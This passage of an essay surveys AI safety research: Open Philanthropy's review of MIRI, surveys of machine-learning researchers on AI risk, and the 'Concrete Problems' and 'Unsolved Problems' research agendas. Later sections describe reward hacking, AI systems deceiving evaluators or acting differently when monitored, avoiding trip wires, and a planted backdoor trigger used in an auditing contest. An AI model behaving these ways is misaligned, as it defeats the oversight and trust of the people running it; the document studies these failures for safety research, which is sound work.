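Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. After the review, it gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It said one could make a case for any annual amount between nothing and $1.5 million.

Much of the case for the grant did not depend on the papers. MIRI had been writing in depth about the problem of giving machines the right values since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and it had drawn capable people into the field. Its staff had also spent a great deal of time on the review, and the foundation thought it should pay something for that time. The foundation was also unsure of its verdict. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. This may have been because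 he understood it best, or because people who find a line of research promising are the ones who spend years thinking about it. The foundation could not tell from the review which explanation was right.

Apart from the five results, the foundation was troubled that MIRI had very little hands-on experience with machine learning, because it suspected that safety research works best in close contact with the newest systems. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of discussing the problem had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of it. MIRI had announced a second research agenda in May 2016, on safe systems descended from current machine learning, but had done too little work on it for anyone to assess.

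In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. The foundation had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement.

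One expert's enthusiasm is weak evidence that a research programme will succeed, especially if the funder kept asking experts until it found an enthusiast. Suppose each expert has a 10% chance of loving a result that will never matter. The chance that at least one of ten experts will love it is then 65%. But after hearing from its advisers, the foundation was still skeptical of the research on balance, and it claimed only a stronger case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. A funder that backs unlikely projects with large possible benefits can reasonably fund work on that basis, but it gives a researcher much less help in deciding what to believe about future AI.

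Dewey explained his own position in 2017. The best case he could make for the programme was that designers who don't know how an AI ought to reason will make many mistakes, and even small mistakes in a very powerful system could be catastrophic. He agreed with much of this, but he knew of no case in which anybody had used a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner to design or repair a working AI system. He would also have expected some early result to apply to existing systems if the approach were going to apply to later ones. He put the chance that a mature version of the programme would significantly help people build safe AI at about 20%, assuming that little other safety research took place. He then halved it to about 10%, because he thought that training machines to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising and might leave the theory with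 little to add.

He also considered whether AI researchers were ignoring MIRI for social reasons. He was fairly sure that this had happened in philosophy, where the few philosophers he knew who had seriously studied MIRI's work on decision-making thought well of it, but it had won less support than it seemed to deserve. He doubted that the same explanation held in computer science, because the reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised the one they found impressive. Soares replied that theory had helped engineers before, citing the work of Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. He compared early design errors in AI to a 1970s choice about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes.

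Dewey's 10% was a reason to keep funding the programme, since few other funders would, but not to expand it. His numbers are personal judgments, like Carlsmith's, and he said that some of his argument would very likely turn out to be mistaken. He did, however, describe what would change his numbers, such as someone using this kind of theory to fix a real system.

### The case for the theory after the review

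The reviewers had trouble saying what the papers were for. One adviser, asked what obstacle to safe AI MIRI hoped to overcome with "Inductive Coherence", answered that neither the paper nor MIRI's blog post really addressed the question. Six years later, Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, found the purpose of this kind of research still unclear. They collected the reasons people had given for it and identified four, which require different kinds of success.

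The least demanding of the four arguments for this research is that it might turn up something useful, whatever else safety researchers do. A stronger argument is that people are too confused about what an agent is to make one safe, much as nobody could have planned a flight to the Moon without calculus and Newton's physics. On this view, the research could be enough if it made people less confused, even if it produced only a partial theory or no final theory. The third argument requires a theory precise enough for engineers to build at least one advanced AI whose reasoning they understand. The fourth requires a theory precise enough for them to predict roughly what any advanced AI will do, including one that somebody else has built by methods nobody understands.

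These distinctions help explain the advisers' doubts about deep learning. If the first very powerful systems are trained networks, a theory of how to build some other kind of machine will help only if developers are willing to switch. A theory that could predict the behaviour of any agent would apply to trained networks too, but this is by far the most ambitious of the four aims, and none of the five results came close to it. The argument about confusion still holds, but reviewers would find progress hardest to recognise there.

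Soares later became pessimistic about reaching the necessary understanding in time, and by 2023 he preferred to stop building more powerful systems. He still believed, as he had in 2016, that safety requires a principled understanding of how the machine reasons, and he still disagreed with the advisers' opinion that people could probably manage without such a theory. Because that understanding was lacking, his belief became an argument for not building the machine.

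## What surveys and interviews of machine-learning researchers found

Open Philanthropy had about a dozen people, chosen for their expertise, review MIRI's papers. Other researchers have asked people who publish at machine-learning conferences broader questions about AI risk, either in long conversations or in questionnaires sent to thousands of addresses. They mainly asked how likely or serious the danger is, not whether an argument about future AI deserves belief before anyone has tested it. We can only estimate how common the objection to untested arguments is from the arguments researchers accept and their reasons for rejecting others.

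In 2009 a panel of the AAAI, one of the main associations of AI researchers, considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about a large-scale loss of control, according to *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021).

### Two arguments put to 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML submissions and found the other five through recommendations. Sixty-six worked only at universities, and seven worked at both a university and a company. Thirty-eight were doctoral students, the largest group. The results therefore mostly describe the views of young academics some months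 before ChatGPT came out.

Gates explained two arguments and asked interviewees for their opinion of each. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive whose owners ask it to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects, although nobody knows how to turn such wishes into a formula. The second argument was instrumental convergence, which Gates explained in plain words using the same example. The AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it leaves awkward information out of the memo they have to approve.

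Of the 95 people who answered the first question, 55 said at some point that the argument was valid and 58 said at some point that it was invalid, so at least 18 said both. Some may have changed their minds during the conversation. Others may have accepted only half of the argument, agreeing that a machine will not do what its designers intended but denying that this is dangerous.

Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who analysed the transcripts, counted anyone who ever called the argument valid as accepting it, which gave a figure of 58%. Counting only people who never called it invalid would have given 39% at most. The second argument divided people similarly, with 55 of 91 calling it valid at some point and 51 calling it invalid. Neither rule is obviously better, so the interviews are evidence that these researchers were split, but not that a majority was on either side.

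The method has other weaknesses. Gates did not ask everyone every question, and sometimes skipped one because the interviewee seemed frustrated or uninterested. One person assigned most of the labels to the transcripts, with help from Gates, and both could see whose answers they were labelling. Gates recruited people by cold email and paid them to take part, so the sample leaves out anyone who would not discuss the subject with a stranger. People may also express more agreement to a friendly interviewer who has just explained an argument than they would on an anonymous form.

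However, an anonymous survey found a similar split on the second argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Of the respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI.

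### Differences between subfields

Gates and Shermohammed also compared subfields, assigning people to them based on their websites and Google Scholar profiles. The table gives the share of people in each subfield who never called the argument valid. Some people belong to more than one subfield.

| Subfield | People | Rejected the alignment argument | Rejected the shutdown argument |
|---|---|---|---|
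| Natural-language processing | 11 | 58% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 42% |
| Safety of current systems and related work | 17 | 18% | 29% |
| Inference | 9 | 12% | 22% |

Researchers' fields may explain the pattern. Reinforcement-learning researchers train systems that act to earn a reward, and these resemble the machines in arguments about AI risk more closely than a network that labels photographs does. It is more surprising that mathematicians and theorists were among the least convinced, since one might expect them to be the most comfortable reasoning from assumptions.

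But the groups are small, and the results depend heavily on how researchers are labeled. When Gates and Shermohammed sorted people by how they described their own work in the interview, 55% of the deep-learning researchers rejected the alignment argument, and the group moved from the more accepting half of the list to the skeptical end. Computer vision researchers were skeptical on both lists. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2022), Gates described the subfield data as more chaotic than any others and did not trust most of them.

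In the same analysis, researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people) and to have a higher h-index, which measures how often other researchers cite someone's papers. If this is right, the arguments did not appeal mainly to people on the margins of the field. But Gates and Shermohammed tested many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some pairs will look related by chance. They found little difference between researchers at universities and those at companies.

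### How probable researchers think disaster is

Surveys that ask how likely AI is to end badly also include people who reject both of Gates's arguments but think AI might end badly for some other reason. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest report in a series that a research project led by Katja Grace began in 2016. The series surveys people who publish at the leading AI venues. The fourth round took place in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, described them in early October.

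Respondents in each round estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The last column gives the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of this.

| Year of survey | Respondents | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Respondents also estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mean in 2024 was 18.3%, well above the median because a minority gave very high figures. When the team combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

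A field that thought the subject was nonsense would not give these answers. The two medians resemble Carlsmith's estimates of 5% and later more than 10%, but Carlsmith was estimating the danger from AI that seeks power, while the survey question covers every route to disaster, including people using AI to build weapons. A respondent could therefore answer 10% while rejecting instrumental convergence entirely.

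The answers also depend heavily on the wording. Respondents in 2024 gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2098. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do any job. The survey team said it was unclear why the gap was so large. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an even wider gap in the 2023 survey, with dates of 2047 and 2116. People who give such different answers to such similar questions probably don't have a settled forecast, and their probabilities of extinction may be no more settled.

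About 90% of the people invited to the 2024 survey did not answer. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, then removed those from people it had invited by mistake. If only 20% of nonrespondents would have put the danger at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%, less than half the share among respondents. In 2023 the team checked for this problem and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the mix of respondents, but the worried researchers within each group may still have been more willing to answer. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues that supplied the addresses. This matters less to readers interested mainly in university researchers.

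Even a perfect sample would not provide the external check Aaronson wanted. Averaging many guesses removes individual quirks but leaves any mistake the whole field shares, and no respondent has a record of forecasting events like this one.

In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a University College London team reports asking more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential threat was not the researchers' main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe in the distant future may still worry more about disinformation this year. In a survey of researchers reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% thought AI research would inevitably lead to systems that match people at most tasks, and 24% disagreed. Four in ten opposed developing AI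 as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour.

Field found a similar mixture of attitudes in his survey, where 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve concern. Excluding safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, would still leave about three-quarters agreeing that technical AI researchers should be concerned.

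Quoting only the 77% or only the 43% is therefore misleading. Most of these researchers seem willing to have someone study the danger, and only 17% thought safety work often wastes time and slows important progress. They disagree much more about whether specific arguments for danger are sound.

### The reasons that skeptics give

Gates's interviewees who rejected the alignment argument gave several common reasons. Some expected that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, or that engineers would test each system and fix its faults before release. Others said that designers would not choose an objective that caused such trouble, that a system does not have to be perfectly aligned to be useful, or that humans are often badly aligned with one another too. Those who rejected the shutdown argument mostly said that designers would not train a system in a way that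 gave it this incentive, and that people or other AI systems would be watching it.

LeCun had given Russell some of the same answers in 2019. They are reasonable inferences from ordinary engineering, where people notice most faults and repair them. But they are forecasts about machines that nobody has built, and they depend on faults being visible in testing, which the theorists deny. A researcher who gives one of these answers therefore often trusts a rival forecast more than the theorists' forecast, and is not necessarily demanding evidence before forming a belief.

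Another 17 interviewees said they were more concerned about people misusing AI, and 11 thought the risk was smaller than other large-scale dangers. Respondents to Field's survey made similar points when he asked them to name the greatest misconception about catastrophic risk. One attributed the most pressing danger to "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another objected that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all", and a third wrote that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own.

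The complaint about evidence appeared when Field asked people what they found implausible in a short text about AI he had given them. "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," one wrote. Another complained that the text extrapolated naively from data points, and said that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length in physics. These comments are only a selection, so they do not show how many people share the complaint. The main part of the survey could not show this either, because none of the nine statements it asked people to rate is about whether anyone can test the arguments. Field based those statements on the most common objections in 42 of Gates's interviews, which he had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to extract.

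Older answers were mostly about what AI could do. In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how far people's concerns about AI came from misunderstanding AI research. Of the 118 who replied, most thought misunderstanding played a large part, and 74 explained their view. According to Grace (2017), the most common explanation was that the public sees a few impressive examples, but these are a large fraction of what the systems can do, and the systems often fail when the task changes slightly. On this view, researchers can solve only very well-specified problems and have no idea how to make a general AI, so human-level machines are extremely far away.

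Grace accepted that machine-learning researchers were likely to be right about the state of their own field, and tentatively came to expect general AI later. This was sensible at the time, but later systems can do far more than those of 2016, and researchers now forecast general AI about two decades earlier than they did then. Grace also suspected that the two sides were misunderstanding each other. Many researchers assume that nobody should worry about something decades before it happens, so when they meet someone who is worried about AI, they conclude that the person expects it to become dangerous soon.

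### Yampolskiy's classification

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the most complete catalogue of such objections, sorting them into six categories. Objections about priorities include the claims that advanced AI is too far off and that current harms matter more. Technical objections include the claims that AI can be just a tool and that people can always turn it off. The third category covers objections to safety research itself, such as the claim that nobody can do it yet. The fourth covers ethical objections, such as the claims that a superintelligence would be benevolent or that smarter beings deserve to win. The fifth contains objections that Yampolskiy considers biased, and the sixth contains miscellaneous ones.

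He also classifies the skeptics. Some, he says, are not experts, and others are experts in the wrong subject, much as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He describes others as professional doubters, as ignorant of the literature, or as familiar only with weak versions of the arguments. Still others, he says, have a conflict of interest because their salaries, grants or shares depend on AI development.

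Most of these labels explain why somebody might be a skeptic without showing that the skeptic is wrong. Safety researchers have conflicts of interest too, since their funding depends on people taking the risk seriously. The cement example is weak too. We trust specialists on emergency exits because buildings have caught fire and investigators have learned who got out. Specialists in the behaviour of superintelligent machines have no comparable record, so outsiders have less reason to defer to them.

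Yampolskiy partly recognises this. He compares people who deny any risk from existing AI to those who deny climate change, but he calls doubt about future superintelligence "skepticism" because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such systems for safety. That reasoning is close to the methodological objection, which has no clear place in his catalogue. The nearest entry, "AI Safety Can't be Done Today", is about whether the research is possible, and a critic can accept that it is possible but still not believe its conclusions until somebody tests them.

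### Why persuaded researchers seldom change their work

Gates asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 with a recorded answer, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of them said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Others said the problem was not theirs to solve, because they had different skills and priorities, or said they were too far from the forefront of the research to be useful. Some said they would first need to see examples of the problem in current systems.

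This last answer is the clearest sign in the interviews of the attitude that Aaronson described. It requires only an example that a researcher can study now, not proof that superintelligence will be dangerous.

Accepting the alignment argument made little difference to whether people planned to work on alignment. Among the 50 who gave an opinion of the argument and said whether they would work on alignment, 68% of those who called the argument valid said no, as did 69% of those who never called it valid. The comparison is imperfect because Gates tended not to ask people who had already dismissed the arguments. Still, it suggests that persuading these researchers would not have been enough to bring them into the field.

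Gates thought that many respondents took the question as a practical one about their careers, asking whether they were free to take on a project that was about alignment, as they understood it, and also related to their existing work. This is a natural interpretation for a doctoral student, who has a supervisor, a thesis topic and a few years in which to publish, and whose peer reviewers at the main conferences expect benchmarks and baselines. Gates concluded that anyone who wanted academics to join should offer them concrete problems close to their current work, because general philosophical ideas would require them to start their research over. Academics were slightly more interested than people in companies, with about a third of the 40 who answered open to alignment research or already doing it.

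Many interviewees also assumed that others, such as governments or the AI companies, were dealing with the problem. Yet when Gates asked 41 of them how they would like to change their colleagues' attitudes, the most common answer, from 18, was that colleagues should care more about ethics or safety. Thirteen complained that AI was overhyped. Elsewhere in the interviews, six said that the field paid too much attention to benchmarks or performance.

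Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. None of the 12 had told Gates they were interested in alignment research. The numbers are too small to support a general rule, but they are a reason to be careful with surveys that count how many researchers say they would like to help.

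The figure for lasting effects is also hard to interpret, because Gates asked whether there had been one but not in which direction. People who had never accepted the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had accepted it. Some of them may have gradually been persuaded, while others may have become more sure of their objections.

### Whether unfamiliarity causes skepticism

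Many people in AI safety think that skeptics haven't read the arguments. A commenter on Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), which published the first 11 interviews, disagreed, saying that many AI researchers knew the arguments well and had read at least part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Gates replied that most of the conference authors had not thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead, or heard of AI alignment. In the full set of interviews, 76% of participants had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

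Field measured familiarity in more detail, asking people to rate their knowledge of several terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". He writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but this misstates his result. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. 63% of the whole sample, and 70% of the academics, had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so the remaining 16% of the sample must have known a little about it. At least 37% had therefore heard of the term, and the true figure is probably higher because the 63% includes people who had only heard of it.

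The corrected result still shows a large gap. Every academic in the sample knew at least a little about logistic regression, a standard statistical method, but most knew next to nothing about a central concept in the case for AI risk. The safety researchers, in turn, were somewhat less familiar with the more difficult ideas in machine learning. But some respondents may know ideas whose names they don't recognize. Just over half the sample expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most knew little or nothing about the term for the argument behind that expectation.

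Field found that people who knew the safety terms were less inclined to see AI as a controllable tool. One of the terms was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, and that fewer people may disagree with its premises than it seems.

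His conclusion calls the relation between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong, but the correlations are modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23. Squaring this gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes with variation in the other:

$$(-0.23)^2 \approx 0.05$$

The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks was only 0.09. The ten or so safety researchers may account for part of the relation, because they knew the terms and were much more worried than the others. Only about 25 people in the sample knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so a few safety specialists among them could change the percentages considerably.

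Even a strong correlation between skepticism and unfamiliarity with the arguments would not show which causes the other. Unfamiliarity may make people skeptical, but people who think a subject is silly also have little reason to read about it, and people who are already worried look for more. For example, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk gave an average estimate of 50.5% for the chance of extinction or severe loss of power before anyone had spoken. The average among researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 16.2%. The two groups differed in many ways and the wording was not identical, but the event itself cannot explain the audience's higher estimate.

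Field's study included a small experiment, which is a better way to separate the explanations. He randomly gave each participant one of four texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. On average they became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

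This counts against the idea that a skeptic needs only to hear the argument once. It does not refute Field's broader explanation, because reading for under five minutes is a poor substitute for knowing a literature. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. None of the three texts about risk was an experimental paper, and Field cites Gates for the finding that machine-learning researchers prefer technical, less philosophical material by other machine-learning researchers. His participants liked Russell's excerpt best, though the differences between the texts were small.

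Field thinks that many machine-learning researchers do not know the safety literature, while the researchers in the 2016 survey thought that worried people did not understand AI. Both explanations may be partly right. A better test would give some skeptics a careful version of the argument and others an experiment in which a real model showed the predicted failure, then compare how much each group changed its views. If the methodological objection is sincere, the experiment should persuade them more.

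### After the summer of 2026

Most of this evidence is older than the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026. Gates's interviews predate ChatGPT, and the AI Impacts survey answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the results, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. When asked whether AI that improves itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most saw the greatest dangers in how people would use AI and in its effects on society.

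In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This may well be the same survey, with a figure that combines those who wanted to stop and those who wanted to slow down.

Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and it is unclear how Cybernews found its respondents. Its questions also differ from those of earlier surveys. If researchers have become more worried, these figures cannot show whether the incidents were the reason, because nobody asked the same people the same questions before and after the summer.

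## Restating safety problems so that they can be measured

Gates's advice for drawing academics into safety research was to offer them concrete problems close to their existing work. Six years before those interviews, Amodei, Olah and colleagues had tried to do this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The six co-authors, who included the four advisers in the MIRI review, wrote that people can discuss accidents without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking such agents often makes the discussion speculative and imprecise.

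"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident broadly, as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system that carries it out produces harmful and unexpected results. The definition covers a machine that destroys civilisation while pursuing a badly chosen goal, but also a robot that breaks a vase, which researchers can study now.

### Five ways for a cleaning robot to fail

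Suppose an office-cleaning robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room. It will knock over a vase in its path if that is quicker, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage walls, sockets and many other things. Penalising any change to the room would give the robot a reason to stop people from changing it. The designer can avoid this by penalising only differences from what would have happened if the robot had stood still, but standing still can do harm if the robot is holding something heavy. Amodei and colleagues suggest testing solutions to this problem of side effects in a simulated room where a program has to move a block past vases. The vases are in new places each time, so the program can't memorise a safe route, and the experimenter can see whether it learns to avoid them without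 being told to.

Reward hacking is getting the reward without doing what the designer wanted. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. Something similar had already happened when an evolutionary program that had to design a circuit to keep time produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. The proposed experiment uses a "delusion box", which lets a program in a simulated world distort its own perceptions. If the program perceives a high reward while its task remains undone, the training method has failed.

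Amodei and colleagues also considered a view close to LeCun's, that each bad objective is an isolated mistake by its designer. They answered that a few general causes keep producing such mistakes. For example, a robot can judge whether an office is clean only through imperfect sensors, so its designer ends up basing the reward on the sensor readings.

The robot should also throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask the staff about every object. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight, meaning how to get good behaviour from a system when people have time for only limited checking. A simple experiment trains a program to balance a pole but shows it its reward on only a random 10% of attempts. If it learns nearly as fast as a program that always sees its reward, the training method makes good use of scarce feedback.

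Safe exploration concerns what the robot tries while it is learning. It should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. The proposed test is a set of simulated worlds with different traps, all of which a careful learner could predict.

The last problem, distributional shift, arises when conditions differ from those in training. A cleaning robot trained in a factory may use chemicals that ruin an office, or try to wash the office dog with soap. Amodei and colleagues suggest training a speech recogniser on clear speech and testing it on noisy recordings and unfamiliar accents. The recogniser may transcribe these poorly, but its confidence should fall along with its accuracy. If it gets 600 of 1,000 words right, it passes if it was 60% confident about each word and fails if it was 90% confident.

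### What the list kept of the older arguments

All these experiments can go wrong in ways other people can see, which is what Aaronson wanted. Amodei and colleagues also conceded that the risk of very large accidents is hard to gauge, and based much of their argument on smaller ones.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still covers the older worries. It suggests penalising a robot for gaining influence, so that it won't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it has no plan to use the water. This is a household version of the concern about machines that acquire power. The paper also warns that if a person supplies the reward, the machine may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

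Amodei and colleagues discuss trip wires, which are loopholes that a designer leaves open on purpose so that the program can be stopped if it uses one. They note that a sufficiently capable program might recognise the trap, avoid it and do harm elsewhere that is harder to notice. This possibility is very close to Yudkowsky's claim that an unsafe machine would imitate a safe one, and none of the five experiments tests it.

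*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems on the list with real cases and looks for what the framework fails to address. The framework probably has gaps, because Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by the stage of technical design at which something went wrong. A hospital's mistake in buying a system that works as designed but is unsuitable for its patients would not fit any of those stages.

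### Larger models and a longer list

By 2021 language models had developed unplanned abilities. Larger versions of GPT-3, for example, had learned arithmetic without explicit training. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues revised the earlier list with such models in mind in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Steinhardt and John Schulman, of OpenAI, worked on both lists. The new one has four parts: making systems robust to attacks and rare events, monitoring them for hidden dangers, aligning them with human values, and using machine learning to make the world around them safer, for instance by finding weaknesses in ordinary software.

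Hendrycks and colleagues expected most of their readers to be machine-learning researchers, so they focused on problems that could be studied by experiment. But they kept more of the older case for AI risk than the 2016 list had. They list self-preservation and power-seeking among the unintended goals that might emerge in a system, and suggest that researchers try to detect and reduce them. They also think an advanced system might learn to deceive people without malice, because doing so could win their approval. They mention two precedents for hiding from a test, simple digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" while being monitored and Volkswagen cars that behaved differently during emissions tests.

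They also propose a contest between attackers and auditors to measure whether anyone could detect hidden behaviour. The attackers might train a face-recognition system to open a door for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery, but otherwise to behave normally. The auditors, who don't know about the jewellery, would get a mixture of normal and sabotaged systems and have to sort them. If they did no better than chance, their method would be useless. Doing well would be some evidence that the method works, though it might still miss a flaw that nobody had planted. Later experiments on deliberately misaligned models use the same idea.

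Hendrycks and colleagues did not think that expert review could replace such tests. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, passed peer review, but nobody found its flaw for years. They concluded that safety methods need time as well as reviewers, which is a reason to start developing them before dangerous systems exist.

### Steinhardt's case for some philosophy

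In early 2022, Steinhardt explained in *More is different for AI* why he did not want to rely only on present systems. He distinguished an engineering approach to the risks of machine learning from a philosophy approach. Roughly, the engineer starts from existing systems, while the philosopher reasons about what a much more advanced system would do.

In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) applied to machine learning the physicist Philip Anderson's argument that a large enough change in quantity can produce unexpected changes in kind. If new abilities appear just because a model is larger, experiments on current models may not reveal how future ones will fail. A week later, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), he recommended thought experiments as a further guide.

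On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the earlier essay objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence of sudden changes came from engineering, and asked for any sign that philosophy predicted them better. Steinhardt replied that each approach has strengths and weaknesses. He thought machine-learning researchers relied by default on about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy when making predictions, and he favoured a split closer to half and half.

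The reader had a good point. Sudden changes are a reason to trust extrapolation less, but they do not make the alternative more reliable, and the next model may surprise a philosopher as much as an engineer. An equal split between the two approaches also does not settle what to believe when they disagree. Steinhardt did establish that an experimenter who applies today's results to future systems is also making an assumption, and that the history of machine learning gives reasons to doubt it.

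### Complaints from inside the field

Many people who took the danger seriously shared the skeptics' impatience with theory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose later scenario Field used in his experiment, complained in 2023 that many alignment researchers were doing abstract theory with little connection to real models. He was very skeptical that work on decision theory would solve alignment, since nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiment. He also thought the field was tiny, with about 300 alignment researchers compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. But he was optimistic because he believed better models were turning alignment into an experimental science.

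One alignment researcher told MIRI's staff in a forum argument that MIRI's attitude had driven people away. He said machine-learning researchers had told him that anyone who raised alignment with them first had to disavow MIRI's contempt for experiments. He had also mentored three people who wrongly believed that they needed advanced mathematics to contribute. A MIRI employee denied the contempt. The employee said that Yudkowsky considered all the field's work inadequate, including MIRI's own, but admired some researchers who worked on real networks. The critic then apologised for presenting his impressions as facts. Another participant was not surprised that an outsider would get that impression from what MIRI had published.

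This is a second-hand account from somebody who admitted he was annoyed, so it can't show how many researchers MIRI put off, but it is consistent with Open Philanthropy's impression in 2016.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, found similar complaints. Nine were concerned that the field relied too heavily on theoretical arguments such as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, and four extended the criticism to the field's research, mostly from the past. One interviewee, Turner, complained of long, abstract arguments that rested on loose analogies and that nobody had looked for ways to test. More may have agreed, since the interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone. Nobody from MIRI was available to take part, so the sample lacks the people most likely to disagree.

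Hubinger defended the earlier theorists by arguing that theory was the best anyone could do when they did most of their work, because there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical. Researchers could have run the cleaning-robot experiments in 2016, which partly weakens his defense. But those experiments would have tested small programs in artificial rooms, and a theorist interested in deception could reasonably have expected to learn little from them.

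Two interviewees also wanted more contact with academia. Seven years after "Concrete Problems", much safety research still appeared only on LessWrong and a related site, the Alignment Forum, where most machine-learning researchers would not look for it. People can share ideas quickly on these sites but usually get less peer review than at a journal or conference.

### Whether the measurable problems are the easy ones

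People on the other side of the dispute suspect that researchers choose problems because they can measure them, and neglect the dangerous ones. Aschenbrenner shared this view, despite his criticism of theory. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works well as long as the raters can recognise a bad answer. He imagined a future model that proposes a business plan with so many steps and so much code that nobody can tell whether it breaks the law. People can't train a model out of behaviour they can't recognise, so the method's success with today's chatbots is weak evidence that it will work on that model. He proposed identifying methods that might still work when people can no longer judge the answers, then testing them on current models.

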